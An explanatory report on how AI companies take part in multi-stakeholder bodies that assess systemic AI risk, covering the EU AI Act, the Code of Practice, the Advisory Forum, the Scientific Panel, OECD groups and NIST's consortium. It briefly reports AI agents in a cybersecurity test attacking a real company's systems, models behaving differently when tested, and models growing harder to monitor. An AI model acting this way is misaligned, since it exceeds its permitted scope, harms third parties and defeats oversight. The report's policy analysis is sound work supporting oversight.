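# Industry participation in multi-stakeholder bodies that assess systemic risks from AI

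## What systemic AI risk is and why assessing it needs company evidence

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk of large-scale harm that spreads across a market, a sector or a whole society. Several kinds of body try to judge how serious it is. Independent panels are made up of experts serving in a personal capacity, under rules that limit their ties to companies. Industry forums are funded and governed by companies themselves. Regulators also convene groups, many of which are multi-stakeholder bodies, meaning standing groups that draw on at least two of companies, governments, academia and civil society. Nearly all these bodies depend on evidence from the companies that develop AI models and the firms that build those models into products. The main question in designing such a body is how much say the companies that supply this evidence should have over its conclusions.

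### Two meanings of the term

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to failure that spreads. In the 1930s, local bank failures set off further failures across the financial system, and economists who studied the bank runs learned to distinguish the breakdown of a whole system from the breakdown of one part. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces this history up to the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who wrote after the 2008 crisis about successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Connections matter most in this sense of the term, because an otherwise sound bank can fail when the banks that owe it money fail.

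AI can produce the same pattern in several ways. If hundreds of applications use one language model, a bias in that model affects hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. If many trading firms use models with similar training data, they may all sell at once and deepen a market fall. Hacker and colleagues add feedback loops when a social media platform builds AI into its recommendations, and lasting distortions when a public institution, such as a police force, relies on a system that encodes old biases.

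The EU's AI Act gives the same words a narrower meaning. Article 3(65), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, sets three conditions:

- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced such models.
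- The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) to the firms that build on it.

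The Act presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

A risk may be systemic in the first sense but not in the legal one. Suppose hundreds of employers screen applicants with tools built on an old, cheap model, and all of them reject the same people. This probably falls outside the legal meaning. On what Hacker and colleagues think is the prevailing reading of the Act, a risk counts only if it is markedly higher in the most advanced models than in the rest. They regard this as a mistake in the law, since it bases systemic risk on the properties of single models, whereas finance researchers look for it in the interactions between institutions. The comparison with other models also makes the category unstable, because a model can drop out of it when rivals release something better, although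 its own risks have not changed.

The legal sense of systemic risk includes cascades but does not require them. One example in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

How a body defines systemic risk largely determines whose evidence it needs. A handful of developers hold most of the evidence relevant to the legal definition, while the evidence relevant to the financial one is spread across thousands of firms that use AI, many of which have never thought of themselves as holding safety information. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently again, classing labour-market impacts and threats to human autonomy as "systemic risks" and cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use. If a panel leaves the term undefined, its members may assess different things.

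### The four risks that the Code of Practice names

The Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and others, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and the chairs who led the drafting assumed that it would cover between 5 and 15 providers. Appendix 1.4 of that chapter, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists four "specified systemic risks" that these providers must always assess.

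- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: a model makes an attack or accident easier or worse. An example is a novice who gets past the hard steps of making a pathogen with a model's help. As Bengio and colleagues report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help of this kind.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A small-scale warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
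- Cyber offence: a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding and exploiting flaws in the software of an electricity grid. Bengio and colleagues note that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, and the evidence they cite for this comes from security analyses by AI companies.
- Harmful manipulation: a model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers. An example is a campaign that holds personalised conversations with millions of voters before an election.

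Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this wider search will get much attention in practice, because the list of four leaves out large-scale discrimination and false output. These omissions made the list contentious during drafting, when some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme harms and others wanted equal weight for harms that people already suffer.

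### Assessment and mitigation

Risk assessment means finding out how large a risk is and deciding whether to accept it, while mitigation means reducing it. The Code separates the two, and a body that wants company input should do the same.

A provider about to release a model with strong skills in biology first identifies the risk and writes scenarios, such as the novice with the pathogen. It then analyses the risk by reading the literature, interviewing experts, testing the model, and working out how the model's answers could lead to an attack. Under the Code, this analysis includes estimating the probability and severity of harm, which the provider may express as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Last, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the results with the risk tiers in its safety framework, the company's document on which dangerous capabilities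 it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk tier is a defined level of capability or risk that triggers stronger safeguards. The provider must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may not have revealed everything the model can do.

If the risk is not acceptable, the provider takes steps to mitigate it. The provider can withhold the model or restrict access to it, train it to refuse certain requests, filter its output, or protect its parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. It then assesses the risk again, and must test several things, including whether its safeguards withstand a determined attempt to get around them.

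Identifying and testing for risks requires a company's technical knowledge, but deciding whether to accept those risks is a judgement about how much danger other people should bear, which test results can't settle. Under the Code, the provider makes that judgement itself and sends its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Other bodies can divide the work differently, and explaining to a panel how a test worked does not entitle an engineer to vote on where the threshold should lie.

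### What companies know and outsiders do not

Outside assessors lack evidence most for models that only the company has used. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts cited in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, say the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that an emergency review group formed. Before that disclosure, an outside panel assessing cyber risk would have relied on out-of-date information.

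Leaks are a poor substitute for disclosure. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether their next models were safe to release. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of that report, pointed out that the report contained no comparable series of measurements, so readers could not tell how far control over the models had worsened or under what conditions the safeguards had failed. The warnings may well be right, but outsiders have no means of judging them.

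Companies also hold internal test results. Developers can test versions of a model with few or no safeguards. They can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which they often hide from users. Published scores seldom show how hard the testers tried. This matters more than it used to because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release.

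Usage logs show what people do with a model. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a study of legal disputes, describes them as the primary source of information on how a system behaves in practice. It identifies seven advantages that AI companies have over those who seek evidence from them, including expertise, computing power and infrastructure. A panel that gets access to a model or a database may still lack the staff and machines to analyze it.

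Near misses are even harder to see from outside. The Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. There is no victim to complain and usually no public trace, so the company may be the only one that knows. Even the company's own records can be incomplete. According to the Code's preamble, information leading up to an incident is often dispersed and may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

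Finally, companies know their own plans, including how much computing power they intend to put into their next model and when training will start, which affect how soon a new danger could appear. The Code therefore requires each provider to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has already reached. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule is still only a proposal, which suggests that the government can routinely see little of this work.

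### What companies do not know

Even developers willing to share what they know have only part of the picture. Each knows its own models well and its rivals' models mostly from public sources. The Code reflects this by assuming that a provider has enough insight into models it developed itself, but that for anyone else's model it needs access to everything a full assessment would require. Some developers exchange risk information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but a single company still cannot tell from its own data whether a worrying test result is specific to its model or common across the industry.

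Developers also lose track of how a model is used once other firms build on it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that the organisations that deploy and use AI tools have the information about real-world effects, though often nobody collects it. Under the Code, providers are expected to document how their models fit into larger systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of it.

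Companies that build on another developer's model can also lack information about it. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of companies that sell AI systems to governments, vendors who had built on models such as GPT-4 said they could not answer an agency's questions about training data or the model's inner workings because they did not have access to that information. A hospital or bank that buys from such a vendor is one step further from it.

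Some harms are invisible to every firm involved. If five lenders use five different models that all misjudge the same group of borrowers, each lender sees a modest number of refusals, and only someone who pools their data sees people shut out of credit altogether. The victim of a failure may also notice it before the developer does. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 attack on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August 2026 incident report. So a body that hears only from developers will miss part of the evidence, even if they are all candid.

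### The best-informed party has a stake in the answer

A finding that a model is too dangerous to release can cost its developer a lot of money. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Anthropic's engineers are among the few people who can explain what its unreleased models can do, and anyone who owns its shares has a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal tie that could bias a person's judgement or reasonably appear to.

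In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn*, that financial interests could weaken effective oversight, and that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept workers from making risks public. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that September that the company had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of thorough testing. Most of these people had left their employers or were in dispute with them, so their accounts may be biased. But the pressures they describe would limit what evidence is produced and disclosed before any of it reached a panel.

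Companies with a stake in AI do not always play down its risks. On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules on advanced AI. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, noted that both pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Anthropic's plan as regulatory capture, in which a public process is bent to serve the companies it is meant to oversee. He argued that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that small firms, unlike giants, cannot absorb.

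Sacks's point about costs is plausible, and it applies to any body whose recommendations lead to compliance work, but it does not show that the warnings are insincere. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Such a delay is expensive, so it is better evidence of real concern than an essay would be, but it shows only what the company believes, not whether the belief is correct. Outsiders who suspect the company of exaggerating or concealing risks cannot check without the test results and logs it holds. A panel therefore needs companies to take part so that it has enough facts, but the public would have little reason to trust a verdict that the companies reached themselves.

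### The early bodies

Companies and governments began setting up multi-stakeholder bodies on AI before today's general-purpose models existed. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which companies, academics and civil-society groups would work out good practice. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from business, universities and civil society, which published ethics guidelines the following year. Both bodies dealt with AI broadly, with much attention to fairness, transparency and accountability, and neither could require a company to hand over its internal test results.

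The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 shifted attention to the most capable models. Governments there declared that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI and asked for a shared scientific assessment of them, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition, published in February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed drafts, but an independent writing team kept full discretion over the content. EU lawmakers sought company expertise more directly. The European Commission's *Recital 111* instructs the AI Office to engage with industry, as well as scientists and civil society, when it adjusts the thresholds for classifying models as posing systemic risk.

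## Choosing a governance model and deciding which seats companies get

An instruction to "engage with industry" leaves the form of engagement open. A company can testify before a body, sit on it, fund it or establish it, and its control over the body's conclusions grows roughly in that order.

### Five models

The table gives the usual pattern for five arrangements. Charters differ, so anyone who joins a body should check each column against that body's rules.

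| Model | Who appoints | Who pays | Who votes | Who writes the text | What is published | If a company withholds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent panel that only hears companies | A government or international body | Public funds | Panel members | Panel members or an independent writing team | Findings and members' declared interests | The panel reports the gap or asks a regulator to demand the information |
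| Mixed forum with company seats | The public body that hosts it | The host pays for meetings, members for their own staff | All members, including companies | Volunteers among the members, or the host's secretariat | Membership, opinions, activity reports | Usually nothing |
| Regulator-chaired group of companies | Companies qualify by signing a code or falling under a law | The regulator, with companies paying their own staff | Usually nobody: the regulator decides after discussion | The regulator | Meeting summaries and final guidance | The regulator can use its legal powers, if it has any |
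| Industry-funded forum | Existing members admit new ones | Member companies | Company representatives on the board | Forum staff and company experts | Whatever members agree to release | Depends on the membership agreement |
| Industry-founded standards body | The founding companies choose the first board | The founders, later perhaps users of the standards | The board or technical committees | Technical committees with many company engineers | Standards, sometimes drafts | The company may fail certification, if the standard requires the evidence |

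An independent panel suits questions that need a verdict, such as whether a developer's tests support its claim that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Its voting members should have nothing to gain from either answer. For example, members of the EU's Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity and mostly work in academia, according to the European Commission. The Commission's call for applicants asked for declarations of interest that extend to close relatives (European Commission, 2025). But a panel sees only what companies hand over or what a regulator can obtain for it.

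A mixed forum is better at finding out whether a proposed rule would work and whom it would hurt. Developers, small firms, unions and rights groups hear each other's objections before the rule is final, and each has to defend its position to people who disagree. The same openness makes the forum unsuitable for sharing confidential information, because no developer will describe an unpatched weakness in its safeguards in front of its competitors.

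A regulator can convene companies directly when they have already accepted a rule but still have to work out how to apply it, as the AI Office does in the Signatory Taskforce for the Code of Practice. The regulator knows the issues and can follow up a vague answer with a formal request. But no outsiders are present to challenge assumptions that the regulator and the companies share, which is one way regulatory capture can begin.

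Industry-funded forums can share information quickly and confidentially. If one developer discovers a new way to get past its model's safeguards, its rivals need to know within days, and engineers bound by the same agreement can tell them. Such a forum should not judge whether its members' models are safe enough, because the members pay for it and can leave.

Companies can also found a standards body, as they have with the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The practical argument for company control is that engineers who run tests every day know which measurements two laboratories could reproduce. Such a body can therefore reasonably set standards for how to run and report a test. Its founders have a much weaker claim to decide what result is good enough, since they may choose one they already achieve.

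### Seats short of a vote

Even within one governance model, a company can take part without being a full member. The European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, written for an earlier EU group of 52 members, let the Commission invite outside experts for a particular agenda item. Observers could join the discussion and supply expertise, but they could not vote or help to formulate recommendations. The group reserved observer status for public bodies, but it would also suit a developer whose own AI model is under discussion, because the developer could explain its tests and leave the judgement to others.

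The rules also separated people who sat in a personal capacity from those who represented an organisation or a common interest. Only the first group had to keep a declaration of interests up to date. The Commission published the interests that the others represented. A developer's engineer who sits in a personal capacity still has a salary, and perhaps shares, that depend on the developer. It is more honest to seat that engineer as the company's representative and count the seat as a company seat.

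A company that uses AI may deserve a different seat from a company that develops it. A hospital that uses AI has little stake in whether a rival's model passes a test, but a large stake in how much paperwork a new safeguard creates. So an organiser might let the hospital vote on data collection priorities but not on its own incidents.

### The EU's Advisory Forum

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed the 60-member Scientific Panel and the 174-member AI Act Advisory Forum (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The Forum is the EU's main multi-stakeholder body on AI, and the Commission chose its members from more than 700 applications.

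The Forum's mandate, set out on the European Commission's *Article 67* page, is to provide technical expertise and advice to the Commission and to the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. The membership must balance commercial against non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, small and medium-sized firms against larger ones. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once. They elect two co-chairs, meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The Forum can set up sub-groups on specific questions. The Commission also aimed for gender and geographical balance among the members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.

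Five other bodies hold permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. FRA (2026) describes the 174 as the non-permanent members, so the full Forum has 179.

The permanent seats for standards organisations reflect the Commission's duty to consult the Forum on standards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains that the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a request for new technical standards and when it drafts common specifications, which are detailed requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. On other matters, Article 67 provides for opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission" and does not mention opinions on the Forum's own initiative. If the Commission did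 not want the Forum's view on loss of control, it could choose not to ask for it.

The company members include most of the best-known Western developers. Lupa.cz's *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, a Czech news report, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, along with industrial firms such as Bosch and Philips and trade associations such as DigitalEurope and the carmakers' group ACEA. These members openly represent particular interests. Lukáš Benzl, who heads the Czech AI association and is the only member from his country, said he would represent the association's members. For systemic risk in the financial sense, much of the evidence lies with firms that use AI, so having them and the developers in the same body is an advantage.

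The Forum started late. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, according to ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025). Seven months later the Commission had still not announced the members, and on 29 April 2026 a group of civil-society organisations and researchers complained in a letter to the head of the AI Office, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026). By its first meeting, held online on 19 June, the Forum had missed the early-2026 work on guidelines for prohibited and high-risk AI systems and the negotiations over the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

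The AI Act Advisory Forum held its second meeting in Brussels on 16 November 2026. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) Europe as co-chair for the non-commercial side and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, for the commercial side. They also adopted rules of procedure, but the announcement gives no details of how the Forum will vote or who will draft its opinions, the rules that matter most to a prospective member. Breakout groups then discussed either AI companions or AI agents, two topics on which the AI Office may want advice.

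More than five months after its appointment, the Forum had chairs, rules and some possible topics, but the announcement mentions no formal opinion. Two meetings in 2026 satisfy the legal minimum, but at that pace the Forum cannot respond to a new model or incident in time for the response to matter.

At the November meeting, information about risk flowed mainly from the regulator to the members. The AI Office briefed them on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. When the Commission wanted facts about recent safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked the companies directly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises press reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are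 becoming harder to monitor. Both companies have seats in the Forum, but Article 67 gives the Forum no power to demand answers from its members, and neither company would want to give such answers in front of the other.

Companies may still value a seat. EcoVadis (2026), a firm that rates suppliers on sustainability, announced that its selection gave it "a direct voice in translating regulatory text into concrete technical design requirements". This overstates the powers of an advisory body that mostly gives advice when asked. But it does show that a company can gain early knowledge of how the regulator thinks and a credential to show customers, even without changing any rule. An organiser who wants evidence in return for these benefits has to make it a condition of membership, which Article 67 does not do.

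### Is a fifth of the seats too few?

ECNL, whose Karolina Iwańska is a member of the Forum, has objected to the Forum's composition. According to ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), only 36 of the 174 appointed members (21%) represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL concludes that groups working for rights and the public interest have only a fifth of the seats, although the Act requires balance.

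The arithmetic is right, but the Act balances commercial against non-commercial interests and does not use the category "registered non-profit". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 150* includes academia and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations) among the groups that should take part. A public university represents a non-commercial interest even if no register lists it as a non-profit. Relying on registration can also misclassify trade associations, because many are legally non-profits but exist to promote business interests.

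If all 36 are non-commercial and balance means an even split, non-commercial members would need 87 of the 174 seats, so another 51 would have to come from bodies such as universities, unions and public research institutes. The Forum may well have that many, but checking would require classifying every member listed in the Commission's register of expert groups by the interest it represents. The figure of 36 therefore does not show that the Commission broke Article 67. It does support the narrower complaint that organisations whose main work is defending the people AI might harm are a small minority. Other non-commercial members, such as machine learning professors, may know nothing about harms like discrimination in welfare systems.

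Even a perfect count of seats would be a poor measure of influence. Google and Microsoft each have their own seat and also belong to DigitalEurope, which has another. Large companies can also reach the Commission outside the Forum. Many civil-society groups lack the established networks and closeness to Brussels that taking part in discussions on the Act often requires, according to the April letter reproduced in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. If only the developer has the test results, it can sway a discussion without a vote, because nobody else can contradict it.

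Companies may, however, have less influence than you would expect from their numbers. The Forum has two co-chairs, who can affect what reaches the agenda and how the Forum presents its views. The election criteria give the non-commercial side one of these posts however many seats it has, and that co-chair comes from CDT Europe, which signed the April letter. The commercial co-chair comes from a smaller firm rather than from OpenAI or Google.

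Better evidence will be available once the Forum issues its first opinion. An observer could compare the first draft with the final text to see whose amendments were kept, and check whether the Commission acted on the advice or explained why it did not. If the amendments of the 36 are kept about as often as those of the large developers, the headcount was a poor guide to influence.

### Expert groups at the OECD

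The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has given companies seats in other ways. Its first expert group on AI, AIGO, did preparatory work for the AI principles that OECD member countries adopted in 2019. The OECD lists 55 members of the group, of whom 33 belonged to the delegations of national governments or the European Commission. Four, including staff of IBM and Microsoft, came through the OECD's standing business committee. Trade unions and civil society each had two members through their own committees.

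This method gives business as a whole a few seats and requires it to agree on who fills them, so a company cannot gain extra representation by applying both alone and through an association. AIGO weakened this safeguard by also inviting 13 experts directly, including Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, and Verity Harding of DeepMind. Counting only the business committee's seats would therefore leave out two of the leading AI developers of the time.

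A later group, the Expert Group on AI Futures, had one company employee among its three co-chairs as of November 2024, Francesca Rossi of IBM. The others were the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Michael Schönstein of the German Federal Chancellery. In its first year the group analysed more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities, according to the OECD's summary of that month's meeting.

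The same meeting covered thresholds for advanced AI, the levels of capability or risk at which someone has to act. In a survey of 166 OECD experts and a public consultation with 45 participants, respondents agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Some experts at the meeting also distinguished measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to tolerate. That distinction is also a reason not to give a company's engineers a vote on thresholds.

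The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. People speak more freely under this rule, particularly if their employer might dislike what they say. But readers of the summary cannot tell whether the participants who doubted that thresholds are always appropriate were developers or professors. This would matter a great deal if the group were setting the thresholds, but it matters little for exploring scenarios, which the group saw as its strength.

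### The consortium run by NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) required companies to sign a contract to join its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as banks that use AI, universities and non-profits.

To join, an organisation sent NIST a letter describing what it could contribute, such as technical staff, models, data or computing infrastructure. If NIST accepted, the organisation signed a cooperative research and development agreement. Under this standard US contract, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment and results, but the laboratory gives the partner no money. US law forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it obtains from a partner under such an agreement.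 Members then joined working groups on subjects such as testing for dangerous capabilities and labelling AI-generated content. NIST drafted and issued its own guidance, and members had no vote on it.

For gathering evidence, this design has clear advantages over the EU's Forum. Members have promised to contribute, the law protects their secrets, and everyone knows who is responsible for drafting. The drawback is that the government can change the purpose of the work. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That June the Commerce Department changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which had housed the consortium, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is unclear how active the consortium has been since. A company considering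 joining should ask NIST which working groups still meet and what the current agreement requires of members.

### Signs of a failing forum

A mixed forum rarely fails openly. It keeps meeting, but its texts come from a few members or end up too vague to use.

One early warning sign is that nobody is responsible for drafting. If 174 people discuss AI agents in breakout groups and no named person has to turn the discussion into a draft, the forum will probably adopt the text of whoever had time to write one, likely a company or trade association with a policy department. The High-Level Expert Group avoided this problem because the Commission's digital department provided the secretariat and appointed the chairs of the group's two working groups. That arrangement gives the host a lot of influence, even over independent panels. The EU's Scientific Panel, for example, can adopt its rules of procedure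 only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement, according to Springlex's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025). A host that drafts should therefore publish successive versions and name who asked for each major change.

Uneven staff time is harder to spot, because a large developer and a three-person charity each take up one line on a membership list. The High-Level Expert Group's rules let the secretariat send documents as little as seven days before a meeting, and less in urgent cases. A member who missed two meetings in a row could be replaced. A company can assign a lawyer and an engineer to a 60-page draft that week, but a charity's only AI specialist may be busy with a court case. The April letter said that civil-society groups and many academics need predictable timelines because their funding is uncertain. Attendance lists and written comments will show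 the problem within a few meetings. If the same few organisations comment on every draft, the forum should give more notice or pay smaller members for their time.

Consensus rules that require everyone's agreement cause trouble because they give each member a veto, and the problem grows quickly with the size of the group. If each member independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, a 52-member group would approve it 59% of the time and a 174-member group only 17% of the time. Real objections cluster, so the true figures would differ, but drafters learn to avoid any sentence that might provoke an objection, such as a finding that a particular safeguard does not work.

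The High-Level Expert Group's rules called for consensus "as far as possible", with a simple majority vote as the fallback, and allowed members who voted against or abstained to attach their reasons. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had watered down its ethics guidelines. He had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, and he wrote that many industry representatives, along with others who wanted a more positive vision, had insisted on deleting the phrase. The published guidelines spoke of "critical concerns". Metzinger was on the losing side, and his opponents would probably describe the dispute differently. If his account is right, the pressure to agree weakened the text without any formal veto.

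At the OECD meeting in November 2024, one expert suggested collecting each member's opinion and publishing the spread of answers. For a question such as how likely a safeguard is to fail, this is probably better than negotiating wording that every member accepts. A company can still insist on a low figure, but readers will see that no other member shares it.

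## Giving company evidence to panels that have no company members

A panel without company members need not negotiate its findings with the firms whose models it assesses, but it has to get their evidence by other means. It can invite companies to speak, ask them to comment on drafts, or rely on a regulator to demand documents. The EU's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office on general-purpose models, can hold hearings and ask the regulator to use its legal powers.

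### Who may sit on the EU's Scientific Panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) created the panel and sets its rules. Article 10 contains the main safeguard against conflicts of interest. Throughout the two-year term, a member may not work for a provider or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The rule covers providers of any AI system, so a professor whom a start-up pays for advice on software that reads X-rays may be ineligible. It does not cover companies that only use AI, so a bank's risk manager could qualify in principle, unless the bank also builds its own AI systems, as many do.

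Former employees may join. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, and Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, are both members. They know from the inside how a leading developer works and no longer depend on it for a salary.

The rule on contracts is harder to apply. Professional testers of AI models need access from developers, who sometimes also pay them. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI models before release. Article 10 does not settle whether a testing organisation's contract with a developer also puts its staff in a contractual relationship with that developer, and the qualification about affecting independence lets the Commission decide case by case.

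The Commission has the same difficulty when it hires experts. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the Commission had hired outside specialists to help regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. One was METR, a Californian non-profit that has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. Many people who can test frontier models well learned to do so by working with a developer, so banning all such ties would exclude much of the field. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on the subject.

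Members must disclose their other ties in a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes with their CVs. They must update it when their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who does not. The Commission also considers possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, so an expert can belong to the panel but stay off a particular case. Article 10 does not mention shares. An organiser who copies these rules should state whether shares, an employer's contracts and recent jobs disqualify a member, and for how long.

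### From a suspicion to a formal warning

Suppose a member suspects that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, but has seen only the developer's published summary of its tests. The regulation gives the panel several ways to pursue the suspicion:

1. Three members can request a hearing with companies and other stakeholders. The chair may then ask the secretariat, which the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre run together, to organise one. The Commission publishes who took part and what the hearing concluded.
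2. If the panel needs documents, the rapporteur (the member who leads the task) can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the members must agree, which means 20 of the current 60. The rapporteur has to show that the work cannot go ahead without the information and that the request covers no more than it needs.
3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request, and takes trade secrets into account. If it agrees, the Commission can send the provider a formal request. Only the rapporteur and the task's other contributors, normally two, may read the reply, and only for a limited time.
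4. A simple majority of the members, currently 31, can issue a qualified alert, which is a formal warning to the AI Office about a model. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue an alert without proof if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It can lead the Commission to demand more information, evaluate the model or request safety measures. It can also lead the Commission to formally classify the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

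Under the confidentiality rule, most of the members who vote for an alert may not have read the underlying evidence. If only three members have read a developer's raw test results, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed must come from members who have not. Developers have good reason to want few readers, because a leaked account of how to get past a model's safeguards would be dangerous. But the panel would vote on better information if the AI Office allowed a few more readers with relevant expertise.

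The panel is also less independent of the regulator than it is of companies. Members can start work on an alert themselves, but they receive fees only for tasks the AI Office requests. Only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for company documents. One member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the Lead Scientific Adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

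When the AI Office refuses a request for documents, it must give the panel its reasons. The regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert, and does not list alerts among the documents that the Commission must publish. The panel could therefore issue an alert about a model, and the AI Office could close it, without the public hearing of either.

### The panel's first six months

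More than 1,000 experts applied for the 60 places, according to a Czech university spokesman quoted in Metro.cz's *Dva univerzitní odborníci z Ostravy budou v panelu EU pro umělou inteligenci*. After the appointments in June 2026, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. El Cronista's *UN* identifies Moës as chief executive of The Future Society, a think tank.

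On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. The Commission lists its topics as loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

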